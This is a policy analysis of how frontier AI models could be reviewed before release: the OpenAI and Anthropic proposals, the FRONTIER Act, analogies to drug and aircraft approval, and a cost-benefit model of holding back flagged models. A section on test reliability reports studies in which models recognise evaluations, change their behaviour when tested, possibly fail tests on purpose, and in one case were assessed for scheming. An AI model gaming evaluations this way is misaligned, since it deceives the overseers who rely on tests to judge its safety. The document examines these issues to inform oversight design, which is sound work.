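OpenAI proposed a compulsory review on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump created a voluntary one by executive order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

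OpenAI argues that several sources of expertise are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper", and that reviews should not discourage companies from releasing a model in stages and improving it between them. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it also says that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. It therefore wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI has an interest in a reviewer that cannot block its releases, because it would be one of the companies under review.

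The duty to publish would still change a lot, because most of CAISI's findings stay private. It would also give CAISI something close to the NTSB's right to a public answer from the Transportation Secretary.

The most detailed criticism is Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares its title with OpenAI's proposal. Khan thinks publicity and the threat of lawsuits would work as discipline for most risks, but not for catastrophes, because a later court award does not undo the harm. The deadline makes this worse, because CAISI is most likely to miss it when it has too much work, and developers could then skip its evaluation. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the model go ahead automatically.

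Khan also warns that developers could temporarily face neither state nor federal rules. Congress could cancel the state laws on the day it passed the bill, but the federal tests might take years to develop. For example, nobody has an agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a tougher penalty in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test advanced models and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying one without taking part. The bill would not ban a model for doing badly in the tests. The Energy Department would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Another proposal, from Senator Mark Warner, would give the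 government 45 days of access to models, 50% longer than the maximum in the executive order.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July as H.R. 9925. It would license private companies and non-profits, called independent verification organisations, to assess the largest AI developers. Each developer would have to hire one and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would assess the developer's internal use of models as well as its releases.

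Suppose Larkfield receives a verifier's report on 1 May that recommends stronger safeguards for Lark 4. By 15 May it must tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 May Larkfield must send this opinion to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted copy of the original report. The July text would set fines of up to $1 million a day for not replying, but none for replying with an inadequate plan. Larkfield could therefore release Lark 4 on 1 June even if the verifier had judged its plan inadequate, unless the department had written rules that required the correction. A November 2026 revision provides for corrective orders, which could give such findings more force.

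The verifier must report at least every six months, but the bill does not tie the reports to launches, so a developer could release a new model between reports. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

A verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's expected benefits. A very useful model could therefore pass with a risk that would fail a less useful one. The test resembles the cost-benefit analysis in regulatory impact assessments, but a model's expected benefits and catastrophic risk would be hard to estimate.

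Developers choose and pay their own verifiers, so they may prefer lenient ones. The bill tries to counter this through its licensing rules. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives verifiers a good reason to report concerns in writing, perhaps including some that are not serious. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

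An outside verifier would still be more independent than the Boeing employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX, since it could work for several developers and would not depend on one of them for promotions. But there are only about five leading US developers, so losing one as a client would hurt the verifier's business. Khan, writing about a similar role for private assessors in OpenAI's plan, points out that private assessment makes most sense when officials have too many cases to handle. With so few developers, government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

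The new Commerce Department office that would license the verifiers could also be short of staff. An earlier draft of the bill authorised about $100 million a year for CAISI, but the July text omits CAISI and provides no budget for the new office. The office would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers could wait a year after it issued the first licence before hiring a verifier. The first compulsory assessments might therefore begin a year and a half after the law passed, even without delays.

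### Emergency orders

The bill gives veto power to the Commerce Secretary, who can use it only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A verifier that finds that such a risk is imminent must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

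According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Every order must state its reasons and the conditions for ending it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

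Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The bill would also make such orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, which should rule out another surprise letter under export law for that purpose. The Secretary would still have considerable power, since a preliminary order could last more than twice as long as the 18-day controls on Fable 5.

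The high threshold limits the power, because a simulation score will rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent. So for most evaluation results, the July text is closer to a duty to respond than to a veto.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In August, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend the bill in September to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). A separate bipartisan bill, which also cited the Hugging Face incident, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch'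 On Risky Systems*.

### The Senate's dispute over who tests

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have discussed letting the government block releases even outside emergencies. According to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing about how much power the government should have.

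They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts. Cruz has said he would like a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Government testers can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, but they answer to politicians. Private testers may be easier to protect from political pressure, but they are not easier to protect from pressure by the companies that pay them.

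Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of these talks and published her own six-point framework in October. Under it, NIST would set safety standards, and government and private testers would test models against them continuously rather than once before launch. This could catch changes that a company makes after release. An aide told Roll Call that government experts would suit tests involving biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators. But the framework sets no consequences for a model that fails. The aide said the senators who develop it into a bill would have to decide how to enforce it, which could include civil or criminal penalties.

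### Amodei's proposal for a speed limit

Anthropic has asked for stronger government powers than OpenAI has. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. According to Khan, the company's accompanying framework proposed tests modelled on the FAA's and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules that would lock in its dominance.

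On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, setting out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of development. The speed limit would make a company wait after training a new model before using it to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. For now, Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. Amodei also wants the government to be able to temporarily halt advanced AI development, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026).

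Unlike most of the other schemes, a waiting period would apply whatever the tests found. No reviewer would have to prove that a model was dangerous, and a company could not shorten the wait by arguing about the results. The wait would also give evaluators much more time than METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1, and it would start before the model could influence its successor. But it would not oblige anyone to act on the evaluators' findings, so Amodei's plan still needs the power to block.

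A wait of two or three months could use up most of a leading developer's advantage if its rivals did not have to wait too. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei describes the US developers as rarely more than a few months apart. A federal law could bind all the American developers at once, but probably not those in China.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei calls stopping or pausing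 AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei also disagrees with OpenAI and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act about the role of the states. Lotz reports that he wants a federal law to be mainly a "floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to be stricter in most areas. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

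Congress has little time left to pass any of these bills. Those still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office did in the previous Congress. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, but the Democrats will have more power then.

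## What the record predicts for AI evaluators

The table answers the five questions from the first section for each system of review.

| Review | Did findings change decisions? | Who decided whether review happened? | Delay | Under pressure | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental impact statements (advisory) | Sometimes, mainly through early redesign and fear of lawsuits | The agency behind the project | Median 2.2 years in 2024 | The Supreme Court and the White House weakened the procedure | Few forecasts clearly wrong, many too vague to check |
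| US endangered species consultation (binding) | Some projects changed; none stopped from 2008 to 2015 | The agency behind the project | Median 13 days if informal, 62 if formal | Congress overrode the law for the Tellico Dam | Unknown |
| Data protection consultation (advice from a body that can ban) | Unknown, because the advice is private | The company | Up to 14 weeks | UK regulator rarely punished anyone | Unknown |
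| Regulatory impact analysis (mostly advisory) | Documents improved more than decisions | The department, in part | Up to 90 days in the US, with extensions | Politicians overrode bad ratings or skipped the review | Unknown |
| NTSB recommendations (advisory, with some duties to respond) | Recipients carried out 82% of those closed | The NTSB | Often years before the recipient acts | Regulators resisted costly changes | Unknown |
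| US drug approval (binding) | Yes | The law, for every new drug | Target of 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | Approvals bunched before deadlines | Some unsafe drugs approved, some useful ones late |
| US chemicals approval (binding) | Restrictions on 44% of notices finished since 2016 | The law, for every new chemical | Over 180 days for most ordinary notices | Restrictions rose and fell with administrations | Unknown |
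| US aircraft certification (binding, partly delegated) | Not for the 737 MAX software | The law, for every new design | Years for the latest 737 versions | Signs that Boeing pressed employees acting for the FAA | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| AI tests by agreement (advisory) | Developers repaired safeguards; no known delay to a release | The developer | None known | UK AISI lost some early access for weeks | Models cheat and recognise tests |
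| US action on AI models, June 2026 (one order, one request) | Two models offline, one launch limited | Officials | 18 days and 13 days | No published standard to restrain officials | Outside experts saw a false alarm |
| China's AI filing rules (binding) | Yes, though refusals are secret | The law, for nearly all public chatbots | Months in one reported case | Unknown | Unknown |

### Predictions and what would refute them

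If these patterns hold, a developer that receives an advisory finding will fix the faults that are cheap to fix and keep its launch date. British departments fixed most of the impact assessments that failed at first, and recipients of NTSB advice seem to have accepted the cheaper recommendations more readily. Of the eleven main AI findings on the public record, four led to documented repairs, all to safeguards or security. This prediction would be wrong if, over the next two years, developers postponed several releases by a month or more because outside evaluators had found the models too capable.

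Developers will also submit fewer models, or submit them later, when they have the most to lose from a test. Companies consulted the UK data protection regulator about once every two months because they judged their own risk, and the European Commission skipped impact assessments for many of its main proposals by calling them urgent. Google gave UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. This prediction would be wrong if government institutes kept testing nearly every frontier model before launch without a legal duty, including models from companies in a dispute with the government.

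Advice will have more effect when somebody can punish the developer for ignoring it. Lawsuits gave environmental impact statements much of their influence, and Facebook postponed its dating service after a visit from a regulator that could have banned it. The EU's AI Office is a good test because it has had the power to restrict a model since August 2026. If developers respond no faster to its concerns than to those of UK AISI, which has no such power, the power adds little.

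A reviewer with a veto will seldom use it. The Fish and Wildlife Service made two adverse findings in 88,290 consultations, and EPA kept 23 of more than 2,000 chemicals off the market. The reviewer will affect developers mostly through conditions and delay, and the delay will depend on staffing. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small to assess models systematically. On that budget, compulsory approval would probably create a queue, as it did for chemicals, or shift the work to people the developers pay, as it did for aircraft. A queue is less likely because there are few leading developers. The prediction would be wrong if a reviewer met its deadlines with its own staff and about the same budget, or if it refused a tenth of the models it reviewed.

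A legal veto will not protect the reviewer from politicians either. President Obama had an ozone rule sent back because of its timing, and the drug regulator's commissioner left after disagreements with the White House. It would be evidence against this prediction if a reviewer blocked a model that the head of government wanted on the market and the reviewer's director kept the job.

Legislators have often created or tightened a veto after a disaster, as Congress did for drugs in 1938 and 1962 and for aircraft in 2020. This is the weakest of the patterns because it has clear exceptions. Congress made chemicals approval binding in 2016, and the EU gave its AI Office the power to recall models, both without a comparable disaster. A US law that let officials block releases before any AI catastrophe would be another exception.

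### When holding back a model is worth the cost

A short calculation shows when it matters whether a finding binds. Suppose a new AI model is dangerous with probability p. The evaluator flags dangerous models at rate s and safe ones, mistakenly, at rate f. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is:

P = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Let H be the harm that society avoids by holding back a dangerous model, and D society's loss from the delay, including lost benefits to users. Holding back a flagged model is worth it to society if PH exceeds D. The developer bears only a share k of the harm, for example through lawsuits and lost customers, and itself loses d from the delay. It will hold the model back voluntarily only if PkH exceeds d.

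The numbers in this example are invented. One model in 20 is dangerous (p = 0.05), and the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones (s = 0.8). A dangerous release causes $10 billion of harm, and the developer bears a tenth of it (k = 0.1). Delay costs society $1 billion and the developer $0.5 billion. The table compares a fairly good test with one that raises many false alarms.

| | f = 0.1 | f = 0.4 |
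|---|---|---|
| Flagged models out of 1,000 | 135 | 420 |
| Dangerous models among them | 40 | 40 |
| Probability that a flagged model is dangerous (P) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Expected harm averted by a hold (PH) | $2.96 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Social cost of the hold (D) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer's share of the harm averted (PkH) | $0.30 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Developer's cost of the hold (d) | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

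With the better test, society gains almost $2 billion on average from each hold, but the developer would lose about $0.2 billion, so it refuses. A binding finding is therefore valuable. With the worse test, the developer also refuses, but a binding hold would cost society slightly more than it saves, so refusing is the right decision.

With these numbers, society wants a hold whenever P is above 10%, and the developer wants one only above 50%. A binding rule helps when P is between 10% and 50%. Below 10% it does damage, and above 50% advice is enough because the developer would stop anyway. The evaluator would have to cut false alarms to about 4% to raise P to 50% with nothing else changed. Better tests can therefore strengthen the case for a veto, but the veto becomes unnecessary if they raise P above 50%.

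The calculation leaves out rivals, who may matter more than anything in it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies racing to build AI that matches human abilities. If a catastrophe would ruin the leader and its rival equally, whichever one caused it, the harm from the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy. Waiting gives a company little protection if its rival will release something just as dangerous. A rule that binds every competitor reduces this problem. It also lowers d, because a company loses less by waiting if its rivals must wait too.

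Reputation works in the opposite direction, because a developer that ignores a published finding may lose customers even when nothing goes wrong. This account also leaves out learning. Testers can use a delay to check whether the flag was right, while the developer can learn things from a release that no test would show.

The calculation also treats s and f as fixed, when they probably depend on the law. A developer whose launch depends on a test has a reason to train its model to pass that test and to tell the evaluator as little as possible about weaknesses. A veto could then make the test less accurate than it would be as advice. But the law could also make the test more accurate if it gave evaluators access that companies now refuse.

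### How reliable the tests are

Nobody can measure s and f for a real AI test, because nobody has a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe. Recent research gives reasons to worry about both, especially misses.

One reason is that models can often tell when they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), written partly by UK AISI staff, tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. The models were asked to identify the tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether they do so unprompted or behave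 differently as a result.

Other studies suggest that models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites research in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. These experiments are better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation alone. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated test recognition on 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead.

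The problem has stopped at least one evaluation from producing a result. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because its outputs so often stated that it was being tested. The developer can still release such a model under advisory testing, but under affirmative approval the lack of a result would block release, possibly for a long time, since nobody yet knows how to make tests that the newest models cannot recognise.

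Developers can at least check how bad the problem is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use by how often the Beam model mentions being tested. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes noted that the user was attempting a jailbreak. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Li and colleagues treat the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests.

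If models behave well only when tested, the test catches fewer dangerous ones. Suppose s falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example above, with f still at 0.1. Then 17% of flagged models are dangerous, which is still enough to justify holding them back. But the evaluator now misses 30 of 50 dangerous models instead of 10, and a veto would not stop the ones it misses.

Testers can also miss an ability because they did not use the tools or prompts that reveal it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the "evals gap", Apollo Research's term for the finding that models which fail a task without tools often succeed with better tools and prompting. An evaluator with ten days may not find the right combination, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

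Hacking tests are more reliable than most. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that they could support a binding threshold, because a model either exploits a real software flaw or it doesn't. Such tests do show what a model can do, unless it fails on purpose. But a model that is very good at hacking may still cause little harm if its safeguards hold and defenders patch their systems, so a threshold based on skill alone could stop models that would have been safe to release.

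Experts have more trouble judging whether a model would deceive its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not scheme, that is, pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. The reviewers found gaps that were important for a decision this serious, but attributed them to the state of the field rather than to the company. They also worried that publishing criticism could discourage developers from sharing such arguments.

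Some of the unreliability comes from the limited time and information that companies give outside evaluators, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes. A law could guarantee more of both without making the findings binding.

### Where the analogies fail

Environmental impact statements mostly advise public agencies, whose managers lose little if a project starts a year late. AI developers are private companies with rivals a few months behind. Drug companies and aircraft makers also face competitors, but a patent usually stops others from selling the same drug while its maker waits for approval, and AI developers have no such protection. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, argues in *What Should Be Done* that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week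 of delay is expensive. The evidence from public agencies therefore probably overstates how readily an AI developer would act on advice.

AI models also change faster than anything else in the table. Most of the older reviewers examine a fixed design, and *An FDA for AI?*, by Carpenter and Ezell, concluded that drug-style approval would fit AI badly, partly for this reason. Ball expects that developers may eventually update a model's weights every day, or keep different weights for each user. There might then be no launch to approve. That is a reason to examine the company and its procedures continuously, which the NTSB and the drug regulator do much less.

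Developers can recall AI models that run on their own computers more easily than any older product, but they cannot recall open models once others have downloaded them. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clear only once they are under way, when they are hard to undo. Mergers are an example, because separating two companies is much harder than keeping them apart. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off Fable 5 for everyone within hours. If a developer keeps a model on its own computers, a regulator can wait for evidence from real use, although withdrawal cannot undo the damage already done. For open models, any binding review has to happen before release. A single rule would therefore be too strict for hosted models or too lenient for open ones.

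Foreign rivals weaken a national veto over AI models in a way that has no close parallel in drug approval. The United States can protect American patients by keeping a foreign drug out of American pharmacies. But if it kept a foreign AI model off the American market, criminals elsewhere could still use that model to attack American hospitals. Holding back an American model averts less harm if an equally capable foreign one will soon be available, which reduces H in the calculation.

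An American AI reviewer would also have far fewer cases than the Fish and Wildlife Service, which recorded tens of thousands of consultations in seven years. The reviewer might see a few dozen models a year from about five leading companies. A small team could examine each model closely, but it would take a long time to learn how often its judgements were wrong.

### The case for binding approval

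*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives the most careful economic argument for letting a regulator decide. In its model, a developer can sell an AI system to everyone at once, or sell it to a limited group first and learn from what happens. The developer ignores most of the harm to outsiders, as in the calculation above, and is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society.

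Making the developer pay for the harm afterwards would solve the first problem but not the second, because an optimist expects to pay very little. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, but it would need to know what the developer believes to set the right charge, and a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule avoids both difficulties because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the number of users. If it limits them, it then uses the evidence from the limited release to approve or withdraw the system.

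The more optimistic a developer is, the more of the harm it must bear before it will hold a model back. In the earlier example, society puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.30 after the better test raises a flag. A developer that agreed would hold the model back if it bore about 17% of the harm instead of 10%. But a developer that believed only one model in 100 is dangerous, rather than one in 20, would put the probability after the flag at 0.07 and would have to bear about two-thirds of the harm before it agreed to wait. Few liability rules would go that far. Limits on what a company can pay weaken liability further, but Guerreiro and colleagues find that their two-stage rule still works under such limits.

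Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which is the weak point of their analysis. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer's optimism is correct, the same rule will keep useful systems off the market. They also model a single developer without competitors and a regulator who acts in good faith, although they list capture of the regulator by large companies among the risks. The June controls on Fable 5 show how a government with the power to stop a release may use that power before it has a standard.

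Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) give another reason for restraint in *Regulation with Experimentation*. They compare approval before sale, withdrawal afterwards and liability, and conclude that regulators should set lenient standards for products that bring large benefits to people other than the seller, because companies will otherwise do too little research on them. An AI model that helps scientists find new medicines might be such a product. But this case for leniency assumes that the regulator can withdraw the product if evidence of harm emerges, so it is harder to defend for open models, which can't be recalled once released.

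Supporters of binding rules also point to companies that do not cooperate. Just Security argues that a voluntary system cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". How strong this argument is depends on whether reckless developers are subject to the country's law. It applies well to an American company that decides to stop cooperating, but poorly to a foreign company that publishes its weights.

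Lawyers disagree about whether an approval requirement would survive a constitutional challenge in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that approval schemes like those for drugs and aircraft would generally be constitutional for AI. The Cato Institute warns that a vetting agency would probably punish politically disfavoured companies, a risk it considers especially high for a product that can create expressive content. A narrow law on hacking or biological weapons would be easier to defend than one that let officials judge what a chatbot says.

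### The case for advice

The best scholarly case against licensing releases comes from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation relies on a single chokepoint. Open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so a government that blocks a release gains at most that much time. To gain more, it would have to restrict open models and approve each new release, and it would need still stronger powers as training became cheaper.

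Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their main example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years and anybody can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. To guard against biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose testing, and they regard voluntary tests before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

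If a few months of warning help defenders, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, it matters whether the developer waits, and the calculation above suggests that it often won't. They also admit that governments have invested little in resilience, so a policy that relies on it may leave hospitals and schools exposed while the models improve. Stronger outside defences also do little about a model that causes harm inside the company that built it.

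Others defend advisory evaluations because they keep relations between evaluators and developers friendly. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) says CAISI works best as a collaborator, and contrasts this role with the EU's system of obligations and penalties. The repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made after private reports support this view. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that under voluntary commitments, developers define the risks, choose the tests and can change the terms on their own. When one developer lowers its standards, competition gives the others a reason to do the same.

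Purely advisory testing may also be unstable. In *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026), Ball and Frazier argued that the US administration had no authority to require vetting and could build a voluntary route with existing tools. A month later the administration had a voluntary route, and ten days after that it used export law against Anthropic. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, had warned that without a settled role for the government, access would happen through back channels. In practice, the choice may be between a veto with published rules and one without them, at least where the government has other ways to pressure a company.

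### Designs between advice and a veto

Four designs would give a finding some force without letting an official block a model indefinitely. Each changes a different part of the calculation. Suppose again that an evaluator flags Lark 4, the model the fictional company Larkfield wants to release on 1 June.

A duty to respond would slightly raise Larkfield's share of the harm, because critics could later quote its written answer. It does almost no harm when the flag is a false alarm, so it suits tests that are still unreliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules, including EU ones, already require developers to give their reasons for releasing a model. But giving general reasons for a release is easier than answering a specific finding, and the FAA's reply after the Washington collision shows how vague even that kind of answer can be. Larkfield's answer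 should also be due before 1 June, because by August people would already have been using the model for two months.

Under a timed hold, a flag would delay Lark 4 for a fixed period, after which Larkfield could release it unless the reviewer gave reasons for an extension. If the $1 billion in the example is the social cost of a three-month delay, a one-month hold might cost about a third of that, though it could cost more if the first weeks of sales are the most valuable. At a third, the hold would be worthwhile even with the test that raises many false alarms, provided that a month of repairs and patching averted at least 35% of the harm. Larkfield's own cost would also fall, to about $0.17 billion, so with the better test it might agree to wait without an order.

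Sexton, who supports a mandatory review, also wants decisions to block a model to be time-limited and reversible where possible. The danger is that when a hold on Lark 4 expires, an understaffed reviewer might let the model through without finishing the review, as deemed clearance allowed for chemicals, or keep renewing the hold until it becomes a veto.

Conditions, such as selling only to vetted security firms at first, make delay less harmful, because the firms that defend networks can start using Lark 4 while everybody else waits. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of the limited trial in their model. Conditions are the usual result of binding review for chemicals and endangered species, which suggests that AI reviewers would use them heavily too. But conditions need ongoing checks, and most would be useless if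 Larkfield published the weights. A condition on sales also wouldn't affect how Larkfield used the model internally.

If Larkfield released Lark 4 despite a warning and the danger was real, liability for ignoring the finding would make it pay for more of the damage. Suppose its share of the harm rose from 10% to 25%. With the better test, its expected cost of releasing would rise to $0.74 billion, more than the $0.5 billion cost of waiting, so it would wait. With the worse test, the expected cost would be $0.24 billion, so it would release the model. Both choices are right for society, and neither requires an official to decide. This result depends on Larkfield judging the risk accurately, which Guerreiro and colleagues doubt.

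The law in several countries may already be moving this way. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, argues that failing to look for jailbreaks and patch them would be strong evidence that a developer had breached its duty of care. Ignoring an official warning about a jailbreak should be even stronger evidence. The Senate draft that Stan describes would write a duty of care for developers into federal law. The threat of liability matters because a company's spending on checking its AI falls to the minimum as its liability approaches zero, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains.

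Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules. The case for liability is stronger when companies know more about the risk than officials do, and when lawsuits are cheaper to administer than rules. The case for regulation is stronger when a company could not pay for all the harm, or might escape being sued. Developers know their models best, but a catastrophe could cost more than they own, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that it is generally best to use both.

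A developer could be required to set money aside so that it can pay damages. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that the leading company in an AI race deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deployment and get it back only if deployment proves safe. The deposit would also give a reason for caution to a company that doubts it will be sued, because it would already have handed over the money.

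Legislators could offer a reward instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting companies that join a private oversight scheme from some lawsuits over misuse by their users, or having courts presume that these companies took reasonable care. This would encourage companies to accept testing, but it would remove the pressure to act on findings if the protection also covered developers that ignored them.

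A company can also avoid the extra liability for ignoring warnings by never being warned. Larkfield might decline the test or schedule it for after the launch. The rule would therefore work only if the law also required the test before release, or treated a developer that refused it as if the evaluator had flagged its model.
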